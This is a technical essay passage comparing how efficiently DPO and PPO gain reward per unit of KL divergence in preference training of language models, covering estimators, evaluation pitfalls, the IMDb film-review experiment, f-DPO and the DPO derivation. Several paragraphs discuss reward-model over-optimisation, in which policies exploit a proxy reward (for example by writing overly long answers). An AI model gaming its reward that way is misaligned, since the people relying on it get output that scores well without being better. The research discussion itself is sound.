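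All these estimators require responses sampled from the policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ computed on tokens from any other source estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. This mistake is easy to make with DPO because its loss already computes log-ratios for the responses in the dataset. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses fell during training. Treating that average as the KL divergence would have given a negative number even though the policy was steadily moving away from the reference.

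Rounding matters most when the policy is close to the reference model, because the log-ratios are then tiny. In *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, Amos (2026) shows that subtracting two separately rounded log-probabilities can erase the difference between them. His examples use 32-bit numbers, where the absolute errors may be very small, but he expects lower precision to make the problem worse. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so a log-probability of about −5 can be off by 0.016, which is a large error if the divergence is 0.05 nats per token.

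A good estimator of KL can be a poor penalty, because training depends on its gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that subtracting $k_1$ from the reward, as PPO does, gives the right gradient on average. Adding $k_1$ directly to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, which amounts to no penalty. Adding $k_3$ to the loss, as popular implementations of GRPO do, gives a biased gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that $k_2$ has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Two runs with the same β can therefore have different penalties, which is a good reason to compare methods by measured KL rather than by β.

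### Length and temperature

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so divergence adds up across the tokens. A policy that diverges by 0.05 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over 200 tokens and 2.5 nats over 50. The RLHF objective, the best-of-N formula and the limit curve all use the total divergence. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the total, summing the divergence at each token.

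Average KL per token can rank two policies differently from total KL. If one policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token over 100 tokens and another by 0.04 over 150, the second is closer to the reference per token but further from it in total, at 6 nats against 5. Length also often changes during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that policies trained against a reward model sometimes write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. Longer answers increase total KL even if the policy diverges no further at each token, so the total alone doesn't show whether length or per-token divergence has increased.

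Sampling temperature affects both axes. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which turns the policy in the table into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The policy's divergence from the reference model at temperature 1 is then 0.34 nats instead of 0.09. If the reference model also runs at 0.5, the divergence is 0.25 nats. Without any further training, the reference model at temperature 0.5 diverges from itself at temperature 1 by 0.03 nats, which would come to nearly 6 nats over 200 such tokens.

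Temperature can affect quality just as much. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, people preferred the PPO policy's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 in only 17 per cent of comparisons. A plot that combines rewards measured at one temperature with KL measured at another doesn't describe any policy that someone could use.

### Choosing the score

In a few experiments the true reward is known. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and to score the trained policies, so their score contains no proxy error. The score measures only sentiment, so a policy can produce repetitive or odd reviews and still score highly if the classifier rates them as positive. Rafailov and colleagues also chose which classifier to use, switching to larger models after finding that the default ones generated poor text and gave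 somewhat inaccurate rewards. Because the classifier's score decided every pair, the labels had none of the inconsistency of human annotators.

For less artificial tasks, researchers often use a large "gold" model in place of people. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Tang and colleagues used a gold model with 11 billion parameters, and policies and proxies with 770 million in most experiments. With a gold model, researchers can easily measure the true reward at every checkpoint, but they can't detect differences between the gold model and actual people. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models tend to be correlated. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness, such as a bias toward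 long answers, a policy that exploits it raises both scores.

The proxy reward is the easiest score to get but the riskiest to rely on, because it hides over-optimisation and favours PPO, which trains on it. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, so the proxy alone would have wrongly suggested a gain in efficiency. They caution that this result may depend on their PPO settings, which were mostly defaults.

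A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually another language model, prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. The wording of the judge's instructions can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's using two different judging prompts. DPO won 47 per cent of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54 per cent when it also asked for conciseness. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Individual judgments were noisy with either prompt. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 to 70 per cent of these comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65 per cent.

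Win rates also compress large differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy whose reward lead over the baseline grows from 3 to 5 gains only about 4 points of win rate, so a frontier in win rates can look flat where the reward is still rising. The baseline determines where this flattening begins. Tang and colleagues used a strong baseline, a policy trained directly on the gold model's preferences. They scored win rates on 2,048 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about one percentage point.

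### Checkpoints, sweeps and pooled results

Some researchers plot only finished runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compares PPO with a related algorithm, plots one point per run at the end of training, with a different KL coefficient β for each. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated every run at intervals of 100 steps, and Tang and colleagues also plotted checkpoints. A finished run shows where a method ends up for a given β. A checkpoint at 4 nats may come from a run that ends at 12, and the same method with a larger β might have achieved a higher reward at 4. The checkpoint still belongs on the plot, because a developer could stop training there. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the two approaches gave the same gold score at a given KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. But checkpoints from one run share that run's random variation, so forty of them provide much less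 evidence than forty separate runs.

Luck also affects comparisons when researchers keep only the best results. Suppose two methods are equally good, and rewards at a given KL vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of 4 runs will be about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.77, so the method with 16 runs will appear to be ahead by about 0.037 only because it had more runs. Searching more settings can also find a better one. This is a real improvement, but the other method may have improved too if its settings had been searched as thoroughly. Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes the advantage due to luck, but only an equally thorough search for both methods removes the advantage due to better settings.

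Tang and colleagues used one fixed configuration for their online method, but their offline results pool runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. Pooling should have helped the offline method, so the imbalance strengthens the finding that the online method did better. However, the fixed configuration came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on one of the four tasks. Similarly, the default settings in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* had already been tuned for PPO, and the differences between its two algorithms were mostly noise.

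Implementation details can also move a frontier, so a published PPO curve describes one implementation of PPO. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a plain estimate of the KL gradient and 18 with their lower-variance one, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and range of β. The lower-variance models made up 76 per cent of the joint frontier and 95 per cent of the part below 5 nats.

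Two papers measure divergence or report reward in ways that make methods hard to compare. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes a method that penalises divergence from both the reference model and the current policy. Its plot uses a blend of the two divergences for the new method only. A policy is usually closer to its own recent version than to the reference model, so the blend probably makes the new method look more efficient. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that DPO had the lowest KL of the methods it tested, at 0.079, but gives no reward for DPO because DPO doesn't use one during training. A DPO policy's responses can still be scored after training, and without that score, the low KL shows only that the policy stayed near its starting point.

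### Is KL a common currency?

Gao and colleagues argue that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to reach the point where it began to fall. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy reward. Their explanation is that a policy can change in ways that are unrelated to the reward but still increase KL. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

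If the reference model opens one answer in twenty with a certain greeting, a policy that always uses the greeting but otherwise behaves the same diverges from it by ln 20, or about 3 nats, and its answers are no better. If the reference model refuses half of all dangerous requests, a policy that refuses all of them diverges by only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on those requests.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless treat KL as a budget shared by online and offline methods, citing Gao and colleagues for the set-up. They reason that methods differ in compute, number of steps and settings, so comparing them requires a common measure. KL applies to any policy, regardless of how it was trained. It is also part of the objective that DPO and PPO are both supposed to maximise, so it is a less arbitrary choice than, say, training time.

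The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they are about different questions. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how strongly a method had optimised the reward, and KL is a bad measure of that. Divergence efficiency measures how much reward a method gains relative to its KL, and a policy that uses 3 nats of KL on a greeting is inefficient in that sense. Gao and colleagues also use this sense when they call reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-N.

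Their objection matters again when someone uses KL as a proxy for harm. Developers limit KL to avoid over-optimisation or the loss of existing abilities. The 3-nat greeting causes neither, but another policy at 3 nats might cause both. A comparison at equal KL can show which of two implementations earns more of a particular score within a particular budget, but not that the two policies are equally safe from over-optimisation, or that the loss function explains the difference when the training data also differ. The average also doesn't show how divergence is distributed across prompts. A policy that averages 5 nats may diverge by 5 on every prompt, or by 10 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

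### A checklist for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison of DPO and PPO, the researchers:

- estimate KL on responses sampled from each policy, with the same estimator and enough numerical precision;
- report KL per response, along with the average length;
- use the same prompts, temperature and length limit for both methods and both axes;
- score the responses with something closer to the true reward than the proxy that PPO trained on;
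- try equally many settings of each method, over an equally wide range, and show all the results;
- rerun the best settings with new seeds and give the uncertainty in both reward and KL;
- compare the methods only at budgets that both of them reached;
- state what else differed, above all where the training responses came from.

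## The experiments that found DPO more efficient than PPO

Two papers from 2023 reported that DPO gains more reward than PPO for the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment on film reviews, in the paper that introduced DPO. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same task with several measures of divergence, and called DPO's advantage "divergence efficiency".

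### The film-review experiment

The task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. The prompts were the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews in the public IMDb dataset. Rafailov and colleagues made the reference model by fine-tuning GPT-2-large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews. The true reward was the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is positive, as estimated by the public sentiment classifier SiEBERT.

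For the preference data, they sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 prefixes from the reference model. This gave six pairs per prefix, or 150,000 in all. In each pair, the continuation with the higher classifier score counted as preferred. They trained the DPO policy directly on these pairs. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs for three epochs, again starting from GPT-2-large, and kept the checkpoint that ranked held-out pairs most accurately.

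The experiments also included PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), in which PPO trained on the classifier's score itself, an advantage no developer has in practice. One version used the default settings of a software library. The other was a custom implementation with normalised rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 samples, and the ordinary PPO runs used the same improvements. DPO was also compared with fine-tuning on the preferred continuations alone, and with unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting.

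| Method | What varied between runs | Values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO and PPO-GT | Target KL in nats | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood training | Weight on the rejected continuation | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred continuations | Random seed | |

The sweep included 22 runs. That total would fit four runs each of DPO, unlikelihood training and the three versions of PPO, plus two seeds of fine-tuning, so each DPO or PPO setting probably ran only once. Every 100 training steps until convergence, the researchers had the policy continue a set of test prompts and recorded its average classifier score and its average total KL divergence from the reference model.

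DPO's frontier lay above PPO's at every KL divergence, and also above PPO-GT's. PPO-GT's reward contained no errors, so PPO-GT must have failed to optimise its objective fully.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO did worse because its gradient estimates are noisy. The formula that expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy contains the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which measures how well the reference model can be expected to do on a prompt. This term is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without the subtraction, PPO's gradient estimates can vary widely, because a mediocre response to an easy prompt gets a higher reward than a good response to a hard one. PPO uses a value function to correct for this, but the value function is itself hard to train. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the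 term cancels. If they are right, better training could reduce the noise and narrow PPO's deficit, and later researchers did get better results from PPO with more careful tuning.

### How little divergence the task needs

Suppose the classifier's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, and half of the reference model's continuations are positive. A policy that writes only the positive ones, in the same relative proportions, scores close to 1 at a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Even if only one continuation in twenty were positive, 3 nats would be enough. PPO's targets ranged from 3 to 12 nats, so a near-perfect score was probably possible within every PPO run's target. A policy that still scored well below 1 at those divergences had mostly changed in ways that don't affect sentiment.

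The two sweeps also covered small divergences unevenly. The program that holds PPO near a target KL weakens the penalty whenever the policy's KL from the reference model is below the target. PPO can therefore drift to 3 nats or more even after the reward has stopped rising, so its points below 3 nats must have come mostly from early checkpoints. DPO at β = 5 needs only small changes in log-probability to fit the labels, so it can finish training close to the reference model.

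PPO's checkpoints may also have been further apart. At DPO's default batch size of 64, 100 steps cover 6,400 pairs. If a PPO step means one batch of 1,024, then 100 steps cover 102,400 generated continuations, and PPO may have passed through the smallest divergences before the first measurement. PPO runs with a large fixed β and more frequent checkpoints would have tested the low-divergence part of the frontier better.

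### Conditions built into the test

Several features of the experiment made it easier than ordinary preference training:

- The pairs came from the reference model, so DPO learned from responses that its own policy was likely to write, at least early in training.
- The classifier that labelled the pairs also scored the policies, so the labels matched the test exactly.
- The texts were short, so a label on a whole continuation depended on relatively few tokens.
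- The reward was a single property that a small language model can easily learn to recognise, and 150,000 pairs is a lot of data for it.

PPO also benefited from most of these conditions. Its reward model was trained on the same clean labels, and PPO-GT didn't need labels. The source of the pairs probably matters more for DPO because its training is offline.

Good performance on the film-review task is also weak evidence of good performance on tasks with longer texts. Unlikelihood training worked well enough on film reviews for Rafailov and colleagues to include it in the plot, but on summarisation its output was mostly meaningless, and one sample consists largely of the word "when".

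### Summaries, news articles and dialogue

For tasks without a known true reward, Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates and did not report KL divergence. Win rates measure which finished model the judges preferred, but not how far either had moved from the reference model.

The main test was summarisation of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from an earlier project that had used a different, similarly trained model, so the data matched the reference model less closely than in the film-review experiment. Judged by GPT-4 against human-written summaries, DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, each at temperature 0. The researchers had hardly tuned DPO's β. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while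 DPO's was much more stable.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 61 per cent for DPO and 57 per cent for PPO against the same baseline imply that DPO should beat PPO in 54 per cent of direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO at the same rate when it compared the two directly under the prompt that asked for conciseness. Human judges preferred DPO in 58 per cent of comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues report 272 respondents. If that means 272 independent judgments, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the result supports a lead for DPO but leaves its size uncertain.

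The same two policies then summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training. DPO's win rate against the dataset's own summaries was 0.36 at temperature 0, and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 0.31 and 0.23. PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels, but this gave it no visible advantage on the news articles.

The dialogue test has no PPO result. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations and a policy based on Pythia-2.8B. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it better than the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead used best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", and DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better.

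Best-of-128 is a poor substitute for PPO in a comparison of efficiency, though it may be a reasonable one in a comparison of win rates. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 3.86 nats, and Gao and colleagues had found that PPO diverged much further than best-of-N. Since the DPO policy's divergence is unknown, DPO could have matched best-of-128 in win rate while being much less efficient.

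### Other measures of divergence

KL divergence belongs to a larger family. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and write $u$ for the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The f-divergence between the two is the average of $f(u)$ over the reference model's responses:

$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

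The function $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the reverse KL, which is the divergence used in RLHF, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the forward KL, which swaps the two models. The table shows the values of six divergences for the earlier example, where the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy always gives the third and best response.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ | Value in the example |
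|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $\log u+1$ | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.85 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | 2.21 at α = 0.5 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\pm\frac12$ | 0.80 |
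| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ | 4.00 |

The forward KL is infinite because the policy never writes two responses that the reference model does write. A forward KL penalty therefore makes the policy keep some probability on every response the reference model might write. The reverse KL lets a policy drop responses and concentrate on a few that score highly. Wang and colleagues wanted alternatives to the reverse KL because several earlier researchers had found that RLHF with it makes a model's output less varied.

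### How f-DPO works

Wang and colleagues replace the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with an f-divergence and look for a loss that needs only preference pairs. At the optimum, every response satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x)-\mu(x,y)$$

The constant $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. The term $\mu(x,y)$ prevents negative probabilities. It differs between responses, so it wouldn't cancel, but it is zero for any response with positive probability under the optimal policy.

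A loss without unknown constants is therefore possible if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds when the reference model does so too, $f'$ is invertible, and $f'$ has no value at zero. The first four divergences in the table meet the conditions on $f'$. For these, the f-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

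With the reverse KL, $f'(u)$ is $\log u+1$, the ones cancel, and the loss is that of ordinary DPO.

The condition can fail with the chi-squared divergence. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.25, solving the equation without $\mu$ would give the poor response a probability of −0.2. The optimal policy gives it a probability of zero instead. A response with a reward of −5 would also get zero, so the policy does not determine the reward.

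For the divergences that meet this condition, $f'(u)$ falls without limit as $u$ approaches zero. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, training can therefore push the loss on a pair towards its minimum by making the rejected response ever less likely, whatever probability the reference model gives it. This is also true of ordinary DPO. The divergence penalty appears in the derivation, but when the labels never conflict, as in the film-review data, the loss doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as β.

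Changing $f$ also changes which policy is optimal, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes. A fair efficiency test therefore has to plot each variant of f-DPO against the divergence it was designed for. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) extends f-DPO to nonconvex $f$. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use f-divergences to measure the trained policy's distance from the optimal policy rather than from the reference model.

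### PPO with the penalty in the reward or in the loss

For the comparison with PPO, Wang and colleagues built two versions of PPO for each divergence, which they call PPO (reward) and PPO (loss). PPO (reward) subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward, as ordinary RLHF does. PPO (loss) leaves the reward unchanged and adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss.

Wang and colleagues introduced the second version because some penalties vary too much to put in the reward. Suppose the policy samples a token that is 10 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy. Before multiplication by β, the reverse KL changes the reward by 2.3, the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 4.3 and the forward KL by 23. If the token is 100 times as likely under the reference model, the changes are 4.6, 64 and 461. PPO's value function has to predict rewards that include these penalties, and the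 researchers found that the large swings made training unstable.

For PPO (loss), Wang and colleagues estimated the divergence with a general form of Schulman's low-variance estimator, which is $k_3$ for the reverse KL. Shah and colleagues later showed that adding $k_3$ to the loss gives a biased gradient, so PPO (reward) is the more informative baseline for the reverse KL.

### The second frontier result

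Wang and colleagues used the film-review task again, with GPT-2-large as the model and SiEBERT as the true reward. Both versions of PPO trained on SiEBERT's score directly, with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. All f-DPO runs used β = 0.1. On plots of reward against divergence, f-DPO's frontier was above those of both PPO versions. PPO (loss) did better than PPO (reward) with the Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and α-divergences.

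PPO was run with four penalty coefficients and f-DPO with only one β, which gave PPO more chances to produce a good result. But β = 0.1 was the default in the original DPO code, and its developers had already tested that value on this task. PPO's sweep varied only the penalty coefficient, while its performance also depends on the learning rate, batch size and value-function training. With a single β, the f-DPO curves also don't show how much the result depends on β.

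The second result isn't fully independent of the first. Wang and colleagues used the same task, model and classifier as Rafailov and colleagues, adapted the earlier team's DPO code, and used the PPO implementation from trlx, a library the earlier team had also used. They also thank one of DPO's inventors for answering questions about the set-up. Their work shows that the original finding is repeatable and extends to other divergences, but it provides much less evidence that the finding would hold for a different task or PPO implementation.

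### Accuracy, diversity and conversation

Wang and colleagues next trained Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless data with each divergence. Accuracy in the table is presumably the share of test pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the response the annotator chose. The other columns are based on 25 responses to each test prompt, sampled at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so a lower number means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

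| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The reverse KL has the highest accuracy and the least variety, while the forward KL has the lowest accuracy and the most variety. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, the reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one pair, and the forward KL, with 139 pairs correct, was not clearly better than guessing.

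The forward KL's low accuracy may be partly due to the choice of β. The forward KL gives an implicit reward of $-\beta/u$, so making a preferred response more likely than it was at the start can raise its reward by at most β, which is 0.1 by default. The reverse KL has no such ceiling. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each divergence.

They compared f-DPO with the PPO (loss) version on the same data, using MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge. f-DPO did about as well as PPO with some divergences and significantly better with others. GPT-4's verdicts deserve some caution. In one published example, the f-DPO model explains how cells make proteins and then repeats one sentence until the excerpt breaks off. GPT-4 noted the repetition but still preferred the answer to PPO's, which was short and less accurate. The MT-Bench results, like the summarisation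 win rates, do not include a measure of divergence.

### The bound on calibration error

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to care about divergence apart from reward. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse, and the researchers asked whether staying close to the original model would limit the damage. For any two policies, their theorem states that

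$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_2)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)}\right]$$

The proof bounds the difference in calibration error by four times the total variation distance between the policies, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality. If $\pi_2$ is a well-calibrated reference model and $\pi_1$ stays very close to it, $\pi_1$ must be nearly as well calibrated.

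The theorem's bound on calibration error is too loose to be informative at the divergences that preference training usually produces. Calibration error can't exceed 1, and if the divergence is the same on every prompt, the bound is below 1 only when the divergence is less than 0.125 nats. At 3 nats, the lowest target for PPO in the original film-review experiment, the bound is 4.9. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a policy at 5 nats may also be better calibrated than one at 1 nat, so the theorem doesn't show that a more efficient method produces better-calibrated models.

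The proof also has a gap. Wang and colleagues define ECE in the usual way, pooling all the prompts on which a model has the same confidence, but their proof uses an error calculated separately for each prompt. Suppose the right answer is yes for 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model always gives yes a probability of 0.7. Its pooled error is zero. A second model gives yes a probability of 0.71 when that is the right answer and 0.69 when it isn't. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.0002 nats, so under the theorem the error should rise by at most about 0.04. The pooled error rises to 0.41, because the two kinds of question now have different confidence levels and their errors no longer cancel. The theorem holds for the prompt-by-prompt error. Practical measurements group similar confidence levels together, which would usually hide a jump like this one.

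In the accompanying experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with f-DPO at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and measured how well calibrated each model was when predicting which of two responses an annotator had preferred. Calibration error grew during training, but grew less with a larger β. This is consistent with divergence harming calibration, but the experiment included no PPO policies, so it can't show whether DPO or PPO harms calibration less at the same reward.

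### Later tests

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the film-review frontier with both DPO and PPO, but several have reused parts of the experiment. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, found that DPO learns better from a given number of labels when the pairs of continuations to be labelled are well chosen. Rafailov and colleagues labelled all six pairs for each prefix, so DPO might have reached a better frontier with the same number of labels. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, compared a released DPO model on the task with methods that adjust a model's internal activations, so their result doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

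*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests both methods on IMDb, using a language model to judge how likely each continuation is to be positive. DPO again beat PPO with a KL penalty, scoring 95.0 to PPO's 91.8, while the reference model scored 89.6. The best score, 98.3, came from PPO without a KL penalty but with a reward model trained to be cautious. The paper gives these final scores without KL divergences, and the reference model's high score leaves little room for improvement.

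The closest later test of the same conditions is on summarisation. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) sampled 278,496 pairs of responses from the reference model. They used a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters both to label the pairs and to score the trained policies. The film-review experiment also sampled its pairs from the reference model and labelled them with its scorer, but its texts were shorter and its reward was easier to learn. The researchers also tested a chatbot task, with short instructions from the Alpaca-Farm dataset. The table gives win rates against the datasets' own responses.

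| Task | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% |

Each method leads in three of the six rows. PPO leads by 19 points in the first row, which is the most reliable because it averages three random seeds while the others use one. Clean labels on the reference model's own responses were therefore not enough to give DPO the higher win rate. But the win rates don't show which method was more efficient, since PPO may have diverged further to get its lead.

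DPO's lead with the two larger Pythia models may be due more to PPO's settings than to model size. Ackermann and colleagues kept PPO's β at 0.05 for the 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models, although 0.03 gave a higher gold score in a later check on the 1-billion model. For the 2.8-billion model, they used GRPO and, to save memory, a reward model of 1 billion parameters. They chose DPO's β by searching over four values with the smallest model.

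Ackermann and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data for the smallest model. DPO did better than PPO when labelled pairs were scarce but worse when they were plentiful. A shortage of labels probably does not explain DPO's lead in the film-review experiment, where it had 150,000 pairs from which to learn a single, simple reward.

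## Whether DPO and PPO aim at the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the objective that PPO maximises. If the premises of the derivation hold, both methods reach the same policy, so neither can be more divergence-efficient. A measured difference means that at least one premise failed for at least one method.

### The derivation

Let $h^*(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which is the log of its probability under $\pi^*$ over its probability under the reference model. The earlier formula for the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ then reads

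$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. For two responses to the same prompt, subtraction gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\,h^*(y_1)-\beta\,h^*(y_2)+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the last two terms cancel. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(y_1)-h^*(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

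The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy π, whose log-ratios are $h(y)$, and look for the π that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

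The earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shows the cancellation. At β = 1, the optimal policy changes the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.03 here, so the differences between log-ratios equal the differences between rewards.

Writing the reward this way loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward therefore leaves both unchanged, and the result has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy π.

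### Why neither method should be more efficient

Suppose the data contain unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses. If annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the policy's predicted preference is exactly $p$. The two log-ratios then differ by the reward gap divided by β. Only $\pi^*$ has this property for every pair, so DPO converges to $\pi^*$. RLHF reaches $\pi^*$ in two stages, with a reward model that learns $r$ up to a constant and a PPO run that maximises the objective exactly. Both methods therefore reach the same point on the limit curve at every β.

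The argument has four premises:

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- the data cover every response that the policy might give;
- training fully minimises the loss;
- the policy class, meaning all the policies that the network can represent, includes $\pi^*$.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

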